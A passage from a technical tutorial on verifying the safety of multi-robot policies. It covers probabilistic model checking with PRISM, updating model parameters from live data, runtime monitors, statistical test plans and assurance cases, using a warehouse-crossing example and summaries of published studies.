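With the yielding rule, the crossing passed its check with a mission risk of 0.4%. That figure assumes that a rack hides A and B from each other in 20% of their encounters. Suppose somebody moves the shelves and the share rises to 60%. The policy hasn't changed, and a blind encounter still ends in a collision with probability 0.001, but the average risk per encounter is now 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006. The mission risk becomes

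1 − 0.9994^20 = 0.0119, or 1.19%,

which is above the 1% limit.

The probability of delivering safely and on time drops even more, from 96.4% to about 2%. Each yield takes 5 seconds, so a mission with 35 seconds to spare has time for seven, but it now has twelve blind encounters on average.

Other changes affect other numbers in the model. Worn brakes would raise the 0.001. If a third robot breaks down and A and B take over its deliveries, those two will meet each other more often. Even with the old shelves, the 1% limit allows only 50 encounters per mission.

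### The live cycle

Repeating the model checking with live data takes five steps:

1. The robots log the events that have a probability in the model, such as blind encounters and lost messages.
2. A program combines the new counts with the old estimates.
3. The program tests whether the difference is too large to be chance.
4. If it is, the model checker recomputes every requirement with the new estimates.
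5. The team keeps its policy if all the requirements still hold. Otherwise it changes to a policy that passes, or stops.

For step 2, Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, give the standard formula:

new estimate = n₀/(n₀ + n) × old estimate + n/(n₀ + n) × observed share

Here n is the number of new observations, and n₀ is the number of observations the old estimate counts as. A large n₀ makes the estimate slow to change. Suppose the 20% came from 1,000 simulated encounters, so n₀ = 1,000. In the first five missions after the move, 60 of 100 encounters are blind. The new estimate is only 24%, which gives a mission risk of 0.47%, so the policy still passes. The check fails once the estimate exceeds about 50%, which takes around 155 missions at this rate. At 250 missions a year, the robots would run an unsafe policy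 for seven months. With n₀ = 50, the check would fail after eight missions.

Another remedy is to use a version of the formula in which each observation loses weight exponentially with age, as Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) do in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*. If the weight halves every 50 encounters, the estimate for the crossing passes 50% after about five missions, however long the robots had worked with the old shelves.

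Fading limits how much data the estimate can rest on. With this setting, it is about as precise as one from 140 equally weighted encounters. That is enough to estimate the share of blind encounters but far too little to check the 0.001 risk, since it took 1,200 blind encounters without a collision just to show that the risk is no higher than 0.0025. Fading therefore works for common events, but estimating the risk of rare ones requires keeping old data for a long time.

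### Learning from failures that haven't happened

A long period without a failure is also evidence. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the risk of collision at a blind encounter is 0.001, but see a 10% chance that it is 0.01. If 300 blind encounters then pass without a collision, the chance that the risk is 0.01 falls from 10% to 0.7%, because a run like this has a probability of 74% at a risk of 0.001 and only 5% at a risk of 0.01.

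Engineers can rarely state their beliefs so exactly. In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) ask only for a few bounds, such as the probability that a failure rate lies below a certain value. Many beliefs fit the same bounds, so their method computes the lowest and highest estimates that any of them could lead to. These form an interval that goes into an interval model like the one for the crossing.

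Experts often know how whole missions turned out but not how likely each transition was. Gerasimou and Zhao therefore start from figures such as an 80% success rate over 200 fruit-picking missions and search for transition probabilities that would produce them. At the crossing, the robots have to log blind encounters as well as mission outcomes, because different transition probabilities can produce the same mission risk. A mission risk of 0.4% fits a 20% share of blind encounters with a risk of 0.001 each, but also a 40% share with a risk of 0.0005 each. If the share then rises to 60%, the predicted mission risk is 1.19% in the first case, which fails the requirement, and 0.6% in the second, which passes.

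### Telling a change from chance

A simple test for step 3 raises an alarm whenever a mission has ten or more blind encounters. With the old shelves, this happens in 0.26% of missions, which means about one false alarm every year and a half. With the new shelves, it happens in 87% of missions, so the alarm will probably come on the first day.

Waiting for collisions would take much longer. Even at 1.19% per mission, the team will more likely than not complete its first 57 missions without one. Watching the conditions that cause collisions is therefore better, but this works only for conditions that somebody thought to log and that the robots can recognise.

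If the team switches policies at a single threshold of 1% and the estimated risk hovers around it, the team could keep switching between two policies. Using two thresholds prevents this. For example, the team could drop a policy when its estimated risk exceeds 1% and return to it only when the risk is below 0.5%.

### How often to check

For the crossing, step 4 takes no time at all. If s is the share of blind encounters and b is the risk at each one, the mission risk is

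1 − (1 − s × b)^20,

so a program can substitute new values after every encounter. Rafiq and colleagues do the same for a robot that helps people get dressed. Their model has ten kinds of state, such as "potential snag" and "abort". PRISM, together with a tool called PARAM, derives the formulas in advance. If a risk exceeds its limit, the robot slows down, uses less force or halts. Rafiq and colleagues evaluated the formulas over ranges of values, but not the whole loop with live data.

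Such formulas hold only for a limited range of inputs. As printed, the paper's formula for an undetected snag gives a probability of −0.35 if the chance of detecting a potential snag is 0.9 and the chance of continuing to monitor it is 0.2. A live system should check that a result is possible before acting on it. A formula also stops being valid if the model's structure changes. If the new shelves create a second crossing, a person or program has to write a new model.

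When a full check takes longer, it makes sense to run it just before a decision that depends on it. Zhao and colleagues simulated an underwater robot that inspects six chains holding floating wind turbines and cleans them if necessary. Before each cleaning attempt, the robot checks its possible plans for the remaining chains. It picks the plan that cleans the most chains while keeping the probability of serious damage within 5% and using no more energy than the robot has left.

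At the third chain, all eight plans passed. The robot's first attempt to clean it failed, which used energy and lowered the estimated chance of cleaning the chain, and only seven plans still passed. After a second failure, five still passed. The third attempt succeeded. By the time the robot reached the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one already clean.

### While the answer is pending

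If the new check takes a week and the robots carry on as before, they will complete about five missions, each with a 1.19% risk, for a total risk of 5.8%. They need a fallback that engineers have verified in advance and that doesn't depend on the estimate in doubt. At the crossing, an interlock could admit only one robot at a time to the whole area. This would be slow but safe for any share of blind encounters. Stopping is not always safe, because a parked robot can block an emergency exit and a hovering drone drains its battery.

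The robots also have to change policies at the same moment. Suppose the new policy makes B yield instead of A. If A changes first, neither robot yields until B changes too. The team should change over only when no robot is near the crossing.

Sometimes no policy passes. When 60% of encounters are blind, the risk at each one has to fall to about 0.0008, and the robots also have to save time to meet the deadline. Moving the shelves back may be the cheapest fix.

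### Predictions for a swarm of drones

In *Successful Swarms* (2023), Gu, Hunt and colleagues ran a model alongside simulated delivery drones to show a human operator how likely the mission was to succeed. The model divides the map into rings around the drones' base and each battery's charge into four levels. Whenever the operator needs a new prediction, a program reads the drones' positions, battery levels and remaining deliveries from the simulator and builds a PRISM model that starts from that situation.

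With five deliveries in the nearest ring, the model has about 1,100 states for one drone, 4.8 million for three and 12 billion for five. An exact check took almost three days for four drones and ran out of memory for five. Gu and colleagues therefore used statistical model checking, which took less than a second for four drones. In 100 trials for each team size up to four, every estimate was within 2% of the exact value.

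This is accurate enough for the operator's display, which shows the chance of success on a scale from green to red, but too coarse to check a collision limit of 1%. To distinguish a risk of 1.19% from 1% with 95% confidence, the program would need to sample around 12,000 missions.

Users can also test hypothetical changes in the model, such as adding a drone, using faster ones or turning off recharging. But only the starting situation is updated while the drones are running. The failure rates stay fixed, and Gu and colleagues suggest updating them in future work on real drones. If the drones began to fail more often, the display would reflect each lost drone but would keep underestimating the risk to the others.

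The 1% limit applies to the whole mission, so a prediction that starts from the present situation needs its own limit. Halfway through a mission at the rearranged crossing, ten encounters remain and the remaining risk is down to 0.6%. That figure is below 1%, but it doesn't mean the policy has become safe.

### Welding robots that can break down

Some disruptions don't require a new check because the model already includes them. *Multi-Robot Motion and Task Planning in Automotive Production* (Wete, Greenyer and colleagues, 2024) models a cell in which four robots weld twelve spots on the underside of a car. In the model, any robot can break down. It then returns to its base for repair, and the others may take over its work.

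The PRISM model runs alongside the cell. At each decision, it lists the task assignments that avoid collisions and respect the order of the welds, and a learning program chooses among them. Checking statistically that the cell finishes its cycle took about four seconds.

Wete and colleagues found no violation of the safety requirements in 2,000 cycles. That would normally put the risk below 0.18% per cycle with 95% confidence. But the PRISM model determines which assignments count as safe, so the result provides little evidence about collisions that the model leaves out. With breakdowns, cycles averaged 28.3 seconds using learning, compared with 29.3 seconds when choosing randomly among the safe assignments. The researchers leave tests on real cells, and changes to the model while it runs, to future work.

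### Robots that update their own model

Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, automates the whole cycle for changes in a building. The robots share a table of rooms, the passages between them, and the goals and risks along each passage. When a robot sees something that contradicts the table, the following happens:

1. Backup constraints confine the robots to areas that the change does not directly affect, where they continue to learn.
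2. The robots correct the table, and a program turns it into a new MDP.
3. PRISM searches for policies that meet the original requirements.
4. Another program picks one of them, for example the one that reaches the most goals within the risk limit.
5. The robots restrict their actions accordingly. If PRISM found no policy, they stay within the backup constraints.

In the main test, two simulated robots had to collect six flags in a building with unstable floors, with at most a 20% probability of damage. A blocked passage and two new passages made their table wrong. By the end of all five runs of 10,000 practice episodes, the robots were collecting all six flags within the risk limit. This took more than six times as long as another of Riley's methods, in which an expert stops the robots, corrects the model and lets them keep what they learned in the unchanged rooms.

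The method relies on robots that always know where they are and recognise every risk they see, but a weak floor may be harder to recognise than a flag. Until a robot notices a change in the building, the team follows a policy based on the old layout. The backup constraints could also fail to cover indirect effects, such as when one aisle closes and its traffic moves to another aisle whose own layout hasn't changed.

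*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes going further, though the proposal has not yet been tested in experiments. A robot would learn its model of the warehouse and continually estimate how far to trust it. If the robot discovered a shortcut it had rarely used, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified, because forklifts might drive there. If a corridor were blocked, a large language model would revise the specification and write a new PRISM program for the verifier to check. A language model that may rewrite the delivery task should not also be able to relax the collision limit, because the new check might then pass only because the limit was looser.

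Two other proposals from 2026 concern the whole mission. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* describes a system that keeps a shared record of tasks, temporary constraints and reserved resources, checks it during the mission, and repairs only the part of the plan that a disturbance affects. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* presents a three-level verification framework for reconnaissance swarms that use language models. Larger physical tests of the framework are still to come.

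### What a monitor can see in one run

According to Manganaris and colleagues, monitors became popular partly because large systems have too many states for full model checking. But a monitor can check only the run so far, which limits the conclusions it can support.

| Property | Can a run in progress show that it is violated? | Can it show that it holds? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B never collide | Yes | Only once the mission has ended |
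| The loads arrive at some time | No | Yes |
| The loads arrive by step T | Yes | Yes |
| The welding cell always goes on to finish another cycle | No | No |
| The collision probability is at most 1% | No | No |

The last row is the important one here. A single mission can't show whether the collision risk is 0.4% or 1.19%, because it could end with or without a collision at either risk. Many missions together give an estimate, but the warehouse would take nearly 50 years to run the 12,000 needed to distinguish 1.19% from 1%. A monitor and a model checker therefore do different jobs. The monitor can stop a robot that is about to crash, and its logs can supply the model checker with data and keep an assurance case up to date.

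An alarm raised when both robots are already in the marked square is too late to prevent a crash. Suppose A drives at 2 metres per second and needs 3 metres to stop, and the alarm takes half a second to reach the brakes. The monitor must then raise the alarm while A is still at least 4 metres from the square, so it has to predict what both robots will do. It can simulate the next few seconds, or look up the collision probability that value iteration has already computed for the current state. Predicting earlier leaves more time to act but causes more false alarms, since most robots that approach the crossing would have stopped anyway.

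### Learning from the overrides

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) combines a predictive monitor with a safety controller that can override a neural network's actions. At each step, it simulates the network a short way ahead. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state, it checks whether any sequence of actions after the network's next one could still keep the system safe. If none could, it looks for a different action.

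Overrides make the motion jerky and are slow to compute. In a simulated driving test, the car was meant to receive a new command every 0.03 seconds. The network needed 0.0003 seconds per decision, but the safety controller needed 0.39 seconds. Unlike the simulator, a real car can't pause while the safety controller computes.

The basic repair is to run the network with its safety controller, record the actions taken, retrain the network on them, and repeat until the controller no longer overrides the network. The retrained network may drive worse than the original, so a second stage adjusts the recorded runs to match what the original network would have done as closely as possible while staying safe, then trains the network on the adjusted runs.

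The test used a single simulated car on a roundabout with an icy patch. After a skid, the car had to return to its lane within five seconds.

| Controller | Average speed (target 8 m/s) | Lowest speed | Average distance from mid-lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
| Original network with overrides | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Basic repair | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
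| Repair close to the original | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

The original network never got back into its lane. Both repaired networks did, without any overrides, and the one that stayed close to the original was also faster and kept nearer to the middle of the lane.

The program stopped once ten runs in a row needed no override. At 95% confidence, a network with that record could still need an override in up to 31% of runs. More runs without an override would lower this figure, but only for the conditions tested. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the network from the basic repair steered towards the centre of the roundabout and briefly left its lane, because it had learned to correct for a skid that no longer happened. The other network stayed in its lane.

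A and B could likewise complete thousands of missions without an override while the shelves stay where they are. Those missions contain few blind encounters, and perhaps none at the spots where the new shelves will create them. It helps to log visits to each state of the model as well as overrides, because a state with no overrides but only three visits is practically untested. A broken range sensor would also make overrides rarer. The safety controller should therefore stay on after the repair, and the repaired policy must go through the same full check as any other new policy.

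## Deciding whether the final policy is safe enough

Suppose the shelves are back in place and the yielding policy passes again, with a mission risk of 0.4% against the limit of 1%. The warehouse's managers must now decide whether A and B may start work. They can't decide from the 0.4% alone, because it was calculated for a model rather than for the actual robots.

### How the cycle can end

If the policy meets every threshold, the engineers can claim that it stays within the limits in this model, for the stated mission length and starting positions. If they checked an interval model, the claim covers every combination of values within the intervals.

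If Pmin is above 1%, they can claim that no policy in this model can pass. Ordinary value iteration is enough to support this claim because it gives a lower bound on Pmin, and if that bound is above 1%, the true Pmin is too. But the claim covers only the actions in the model, so adding a lower speed might still produce a policy that passes. If a repair program gives up, as ReachECO does when it returns "unknown", that doesn't show that no policy can pass.

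The cycle can also run out of time or memory. In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the fastest way for two drones to find an object on a grid. The model had 53,832 states for a 3 × 3 grid, 15.6 million for 4 × 4 and 293 million for 5 × 4. Letting one drone wait at the base raised the 5 × 4 total to 691 million, and the check took over four hours. These results are from 2018, but faster computers don't help much when adding four cells multiplies the number of states by 19. Giaquinta and colleagues conclude that real applications need abstraction.

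An unfinished check can still give an answer. If interval iteration stops early with bounds of 0.1% and 0.8%, the policy passes, and with bounds of 1.2% and 5%, it fails. If the bounds are 0.1% and 3%, the result is "unknown" and should not be reported as "no violation found". Budde and colleagues recommend the same three answers for sampled runs: yes if the whole confidence interval is within the limit, no if all of it is above, and unknown otherwise.

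### How many clean missions a claim needs

Suppose the engineers want to show by testing alone that the mission risk is below 1%. A robot team with a risk of exactly 1% completes n missions without a collision with probability 0.99^n. That probability drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 missions without a collision support the claim with 95% confidence.

The 95% means that a team with a risk of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% probability that this team is safe. The two-sided intervals quoted earlier allow only 2.5% for error in this direction, so a test based on them would require 368 missions. The car controller that had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs would pass either test, but that result applies only to the simulator.

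The choice of statistical method can greatly affect both the number of missions required and the soundness of the result. Some tools use the Okamoto bound, which is sound but would require 14,979 clean missions for the same claim. According to Budde and colleagues, PRISM's default method isn't sound for probabilities.

At the crossing, the engineers can save time by testing only blind encounters. If clear encounters carry no risk and 20% of encounters are blind, the risk b of each blind encounter has to satisfy

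1 − (1 − 0.2 × b)^20 ≤ 0.01,

so b can be at most 0.00251. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 1,192 blind encounters without a collision. About 298 ordinary missions contain that many, and at 250 missions a year they would take 14 months. If the team stages the encounters at two minutes each, it needs only 40 hours.

A safe team may well fail this test. If the true risk is 0.001, as in the model, the chance of 1,192 encounters without a collision is 0.999^1192, or about 30%. A safe team is more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few collisions. For example, the engineers could decide in advance to accept up to six collisions in about 4,700 blind encounters. This gives the same confidence, and a team with a risk of 0.001 passes 80% of the time. They can't switch to the longer test after seeing the first collision, because that would give an unsafe team a second chance to pass.

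The shortcut relies on two assumptions that need evidence of their own:

- **The share of blind encounters.** To allow for a share of up to 25%, the engineers can reserve half of the 5% error for estimating the share. The test then needs 1,834 clean blind encounters. If 200 of 1,000 logged encounters were blind, that would be enough to show that the share is below 25%.
- **The safety of clear encounters.** A risk of only 0.0004 at each clear encounter would raise the mission risk from 0.4% to 1.03%.

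Testing 299 complete missions avoids both assumptions, which may justify the longer wait.

### Testing one candidate after another

The refinement cycle produces many candidates, and each test gives an unsafe one another chance to slip through. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%.

This is the worst case, in which every candidate is only just over the limit. The old policy, with its 3.9% risk, would almost never complete 299 missions without a failure.

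One remedy is to allow only a 0.5% error per candidate, which requires 528 clean missions for each. Another is to refine with whatever data is convenient, choose one finalist, and test it on 299 new missions.

| Plan | Missions | Chance of accepting an unsafe policy | Chance that a policy with a risk of 0.4% passes its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 missions for each of ten candidates | 2,990 | up to 40% | 30% |
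| 528 missions for each of ten candidates | 5,280 | up to 5% | 12% |
| One final test | 299, plus those used in refinement | up to 5% | 30% |

The final test is usually the better choice because it uses fewer resources and rejects fewer safe policies. It can't include the missions used in refinement, because the engineers chose the final policy partly for doing well on them.

If the finalist fails, its 299 missions can be used for refinement, but the next finalist needs new ones. Each repeat of the final test gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck, so a team that expects several attempts should divide the 5% error allowance in advance. It could allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The first test then takes 368 missions and the second 437, and the total chance of accepting an unsafe policy never exceeds 5%.

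Exact model checking doesn't have this problem because it involves no sampling, so checking a hundred candidates in the same model doesn't make any of the results less accurate. But the search can still fit the policy to the model's errors. Suppose that A can choose between ten routes, which all have a true collision risk of 0.002 per encounter, and that the engineers estimated each risk from 1,000 simulated encounters. The chance that at least one route had no collisions in its simulations is 77%. Synthesis will then choose such a route, and the model checker will correctly compute a risk of 0 from the wrong estimate. Running the check again will give the same result, so only new data on the chosen route can reveal the error.

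### Where the robots can differ from the model

| Gap | Example at the crossing | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities | New shelves make more encounters blind | Compare the logged rates with the range in which the policy still passes |
| Missing hazards | A load falls off and blocks the way | Look for failures in simulations and trials that match no path in the model |
| Dependent events | A wet floor affects every encounter that day | Spread the trials over different days, floors and loads, and see whether near misses cluster |
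| Untested starting positions | A power cut leaves A halfway down an aisle | Compute the risk from every permitted start, then run trials from the worst ones |
| Different software | An update changes how the robot rounds its position | Feed logged situations to the robot's own code and compare its actions with the checked policy's |

Dependent events can also undermine the test plan. If collisions happen only on a wet floor, 1,192 collision-free encounters on a dry floor provide no evidence about safety on a wet one.

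Perception errors belong in the model if engineers can measure them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a framework that accounts for the uncertainty of learned perception when verifying mobile robots. At the crossing, A might fail to recognise 5% of blind encounters and drive on with the old risk of 0.01. The average risk at a blind encounter would then be 0.00145 and the mission risk 0.58%, which still passes.

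The last row of the table also applies to copied policies, such as the drones' decision trees, which needed a separate comparison with the original networks.

### A handover checked in three ways

Developers rarely use model checking for this kind of evidence. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed how autonomous functions are checked and received 34 responses to that question. Simulation-based testing was the most common method, at 20%, and automated model analysis was the least common, at 3%.

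*Corroborative verification* combines the two with physical trials. Engineers check the same requirement with each method. If the results disagree, they look for the cause and correct the model, the simulator or the requirement. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies this to a robot that hands objects to a person. The robot should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, touching it and pulling on it. At least 95% of handovers should succeed in a factory, and at least 60% in a research laboratory.

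| Step | Handovers that succeed |
|---|---|
| First PRISM model, with guessed sensor errors | almost 100% |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Trials with ten volunteers, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Adjusted simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| PRISM model with measured sensor errors | almost 100% |
| PRISM model with one reading per sensor and handover | 90.0% |
| PRISM model that also includes dropped objects and a software crash | 88.0% |

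The first disagreement arose because the simulated robot sometimes dropped the object, a hazard missing from the PRISM model. The simulator exaggerated the problem, with drops in 20% of runs compared with 3 in 100 when the researchers tested the real robot's grip.

The PRISM model also treated dependent events as independent. In the trials, the pressure sensor failed to register the person's pull in about 7% of handovers, because some volunteers pulled too gently. The model applied this rate to each reading separately and let the robot keep reading for up to 100 seconds, which made success almost certain. But someone who pulls too gently is likely to fail on the next reading as well. Allowing only one reading per handover lowered the calculated probability of success from almost 100% to 90.0%.

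The software crash occurred once in the 500 adjusted simulations, when the control program couldn't connect to the motion planner in time. A fault this rare has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 real handovers, so it is worth running many simulations with the robot's actual code.

The agreement among the three final figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Webster and colleagues had adjusted both the simulator and the PRISM model to match the trials. They report an average of 87.9% ± 0.1%, but this margin only describes how close the figures are to one another. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 88 successes in 100 trials runs from 80.0% to 93.6%, and even this interval assumes that ten handovers by the same person are independent. The whole interval is above the 60% required for the laboratory but below the 95% required for the factory, so the robot meets only the laboratory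 requirement.

A model can match the trials on one requirement and still be unreliable on others. One requirement was that the robot never hand the object to someone who isn't ready, and PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that it would be met. But the model assumed that the person was always ready and that the sensors never gave false positives. The volunteers were always ready too, so no trial tested the requirement. Another requirement limited the robot's speed at the start, and the robot exceeded that limit in 20 of 98 trials. The PRISM model didn't include speed, so it could not have predicted this.

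If the methods still disagree after several rounds, Webster and colleagues suggest claiming only what all of them support. For example, if the methods' estimates of a system's reliability are 92%, 98% and 93%, the claim would be "at least 92%". For sampled results, using the lower end of each confidence interval is safer. If the 92% came from 100 trials, the lower end would be 85%.

### Five robots and a fire exit

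Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, did something similar with a team of five robots, which collected carriers in a cloakroom and took them to a delivery area, moving at random and avoiding obstacles. The robots were never supposed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one was supposed to be in the amber zone around it.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one, and five with real robots. They also built PRISM models from the simulation data. The robots broke the red-zone rule at every level, so the designers could be confident that the behaviour had to change. The PRISM models add little independent support for that conclusion, since any error in the simulators would carry over to them.

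The amounts differed considerably. Each trial lasted 200 seconds, and these are the average times:

| Situation | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

If the rule had allowed 20 seconds with more than one robot in the amber zone, the team would have passed in simulation but failed in reality. Five trials are enough to discover a common violation, but five trials without one would have shown only that the risk of a violation was below 45%.

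The logs also had gaps. The tracking cameras lost robots under the carriers, once for 22.8 seconds, and recorded positions only 79% to 90% of the time. A safety test should count such gaps as possible violations, or use a second sensor to fill them.

### Combining a few real trials with many simulations

If real trials are expensive, simulations can replace some of them without biasing the result. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeat each real trial in simulation and use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated runs:

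estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The second average covers only the paired trials. The confidence interval accounts for that average's uncertainty, so a poor simulator widens the interval but doesn't make it invalid.

In tests with a robot arm, the researchers compared the method with testing on hardware alone. To get similarly narrow intervals, the method needed on average over 25% fewer real trials for one policy and over 20% fewer for another. In one setting, the simulated scores were unrelated to the real ones, and the method saved no real trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach and reserves about nine tenths of the allowed error for the paired comparison.

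For rare collisions, the saving can disappear. At the crossing,

real risk ≤ simulated risk + probability of a collision that the simulation misses.

If a very large number of simulations puts the first term at 0.4%, the second can be at most 0.6%. Showing this takes 498 paired missions without a missed collision, compared with 299 for the test without a simulator. But a real collision doesn't fail the paired test if the matching simulation also has one. The extra missions are therefore worthwhile only if the simulator can predict which missions end in a collision.

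### From a PRISM result to an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It should show what each claim depends on, so people know which claims to review when something changes.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automate part of this for a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down if it finds raised radiation and stops if the level is critical. The PRISM model's assumptions include a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move and a 2% chance of a critical reading.

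Whenever someone saves the requirements file, a program called PRISM2GSN runs PRISM again and rewrites the argument. The argument's main goal is that the robot satisfies all the requirements. Each requirement has its own subgoal, linked to its formula and result. Engineers then add notes by hand, for example to mark a claim that needs evidence from the running robot. The researchers have built only this design stage and leave updates from live data to future work.

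Automatic updates prevent copying errors, but they don't show whether a formula expresses the intended requirement. One requirement is that raised radiation always makes the robot slow down. The published formula is

P≥1 [F (rad=1 & sw=1)],

where rad=1 means raised radiation and sw=1 means the slow mode. As written, it requires the robot to encounter raised radiation on every mission, so an uneventful patrol violates it. The formula should use G: whenever radiation is raised, the robot slows down or stops.

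A more serious problem is that, after a critical reading, the model has one command that stops the robot and another that sends it on to the next point. PRISM chooses between available commands with equal probability in a Markov chain, so the modelled robot is as likely to drive on as to stop. The two commands need to be coordinated before anyone relies on the results.

An assurance case for the crossing would therefore need more than the PRISM result. The main claim might be that, with the present shelves and software, A and B collide in at most 1% of missions. Supporting claims would cover the formula, the share of blind encounters, the final test and whether the installed policy matches the checked one. The case should also list the events that require it to be reviewed again, such as moved shelves or a software update, and link them to the checks on running robots.

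### What safety rules ask for

Many robot safety rules concern physical behaviour rather than the probability of an accident per mission. Webster and colleagues drew on ISO 10218 for industrial robots, ISO 13482 for personal care robots and ISO 15066 for collaborative robots, in editions from 2011 to 2016. A new edition of ISO 10218 came out in 2025. One of their requirements limits the robot's hand to less than 250 mm per second within 10 cm of a person. A model can help check such a rule only if it includes speeds and distances.

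Machine safety standards accept some calculated probabilities. ISO 13849-1 grades the safety-related parts of a control system, such as an emergency stop, by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For performance level d, a common requirement for robots, that probability must be below one in a million. Demonstrating this by testing would take about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years for one machine, so manufacturers calculate the probability from the design and data on the components.

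This doesn't mean an assessor will accept a collision probability from PRISM. The two figures measure different things, and the 1% limit at the crossing is very loose by comparison. With 20-minute missions, that limit allows a collision risk of about 3% per hour. If people use the crossing, a certified safety function, such as a scanner that stops the robots, should protect them, not the policy alone.

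The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published joint principles for AI in 2024. According to a summary by Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, the regulators ask for assurance in proportion to the system's autonomy and the possible harm, clear separation between components, attention to human factors, and up-to-date safety documents. The summary includes no numerical limit on risk and doesn't describe a model checker's result as sufficient. Before they start, engineers should therefore agree with the assessor on which claims may rest on a model.

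### A checklist for reviewers

1. Does the formula define the bad event, the mission length and the starting positions, and would a team that obviously crashes fail it?
2. Does one policy meet all the requirements, including the delivery deadline?
3. Is the reported risk an upper bound, or only the value at which the program stopped?
4. Where does each probability come from, and which ones would change the verdict if they were wrong?
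5. How many candidates did the engineers test, and did the final test use new data?
6. Did they fix the number of missions and the permitted number of collisions in advance?
7. Did the trials include wet floors, worn brakes, heavy loads and restarts after a power cut?
8. Did any simulation or trial fail in a way that the model doesn't contain?
9. How do they know that the robots run the policy they checked?
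10. If several methods agree, did the engineers adjust one to match another?
11. Which changes end the approval, who watches for them, and what do the robots do in the meantime?
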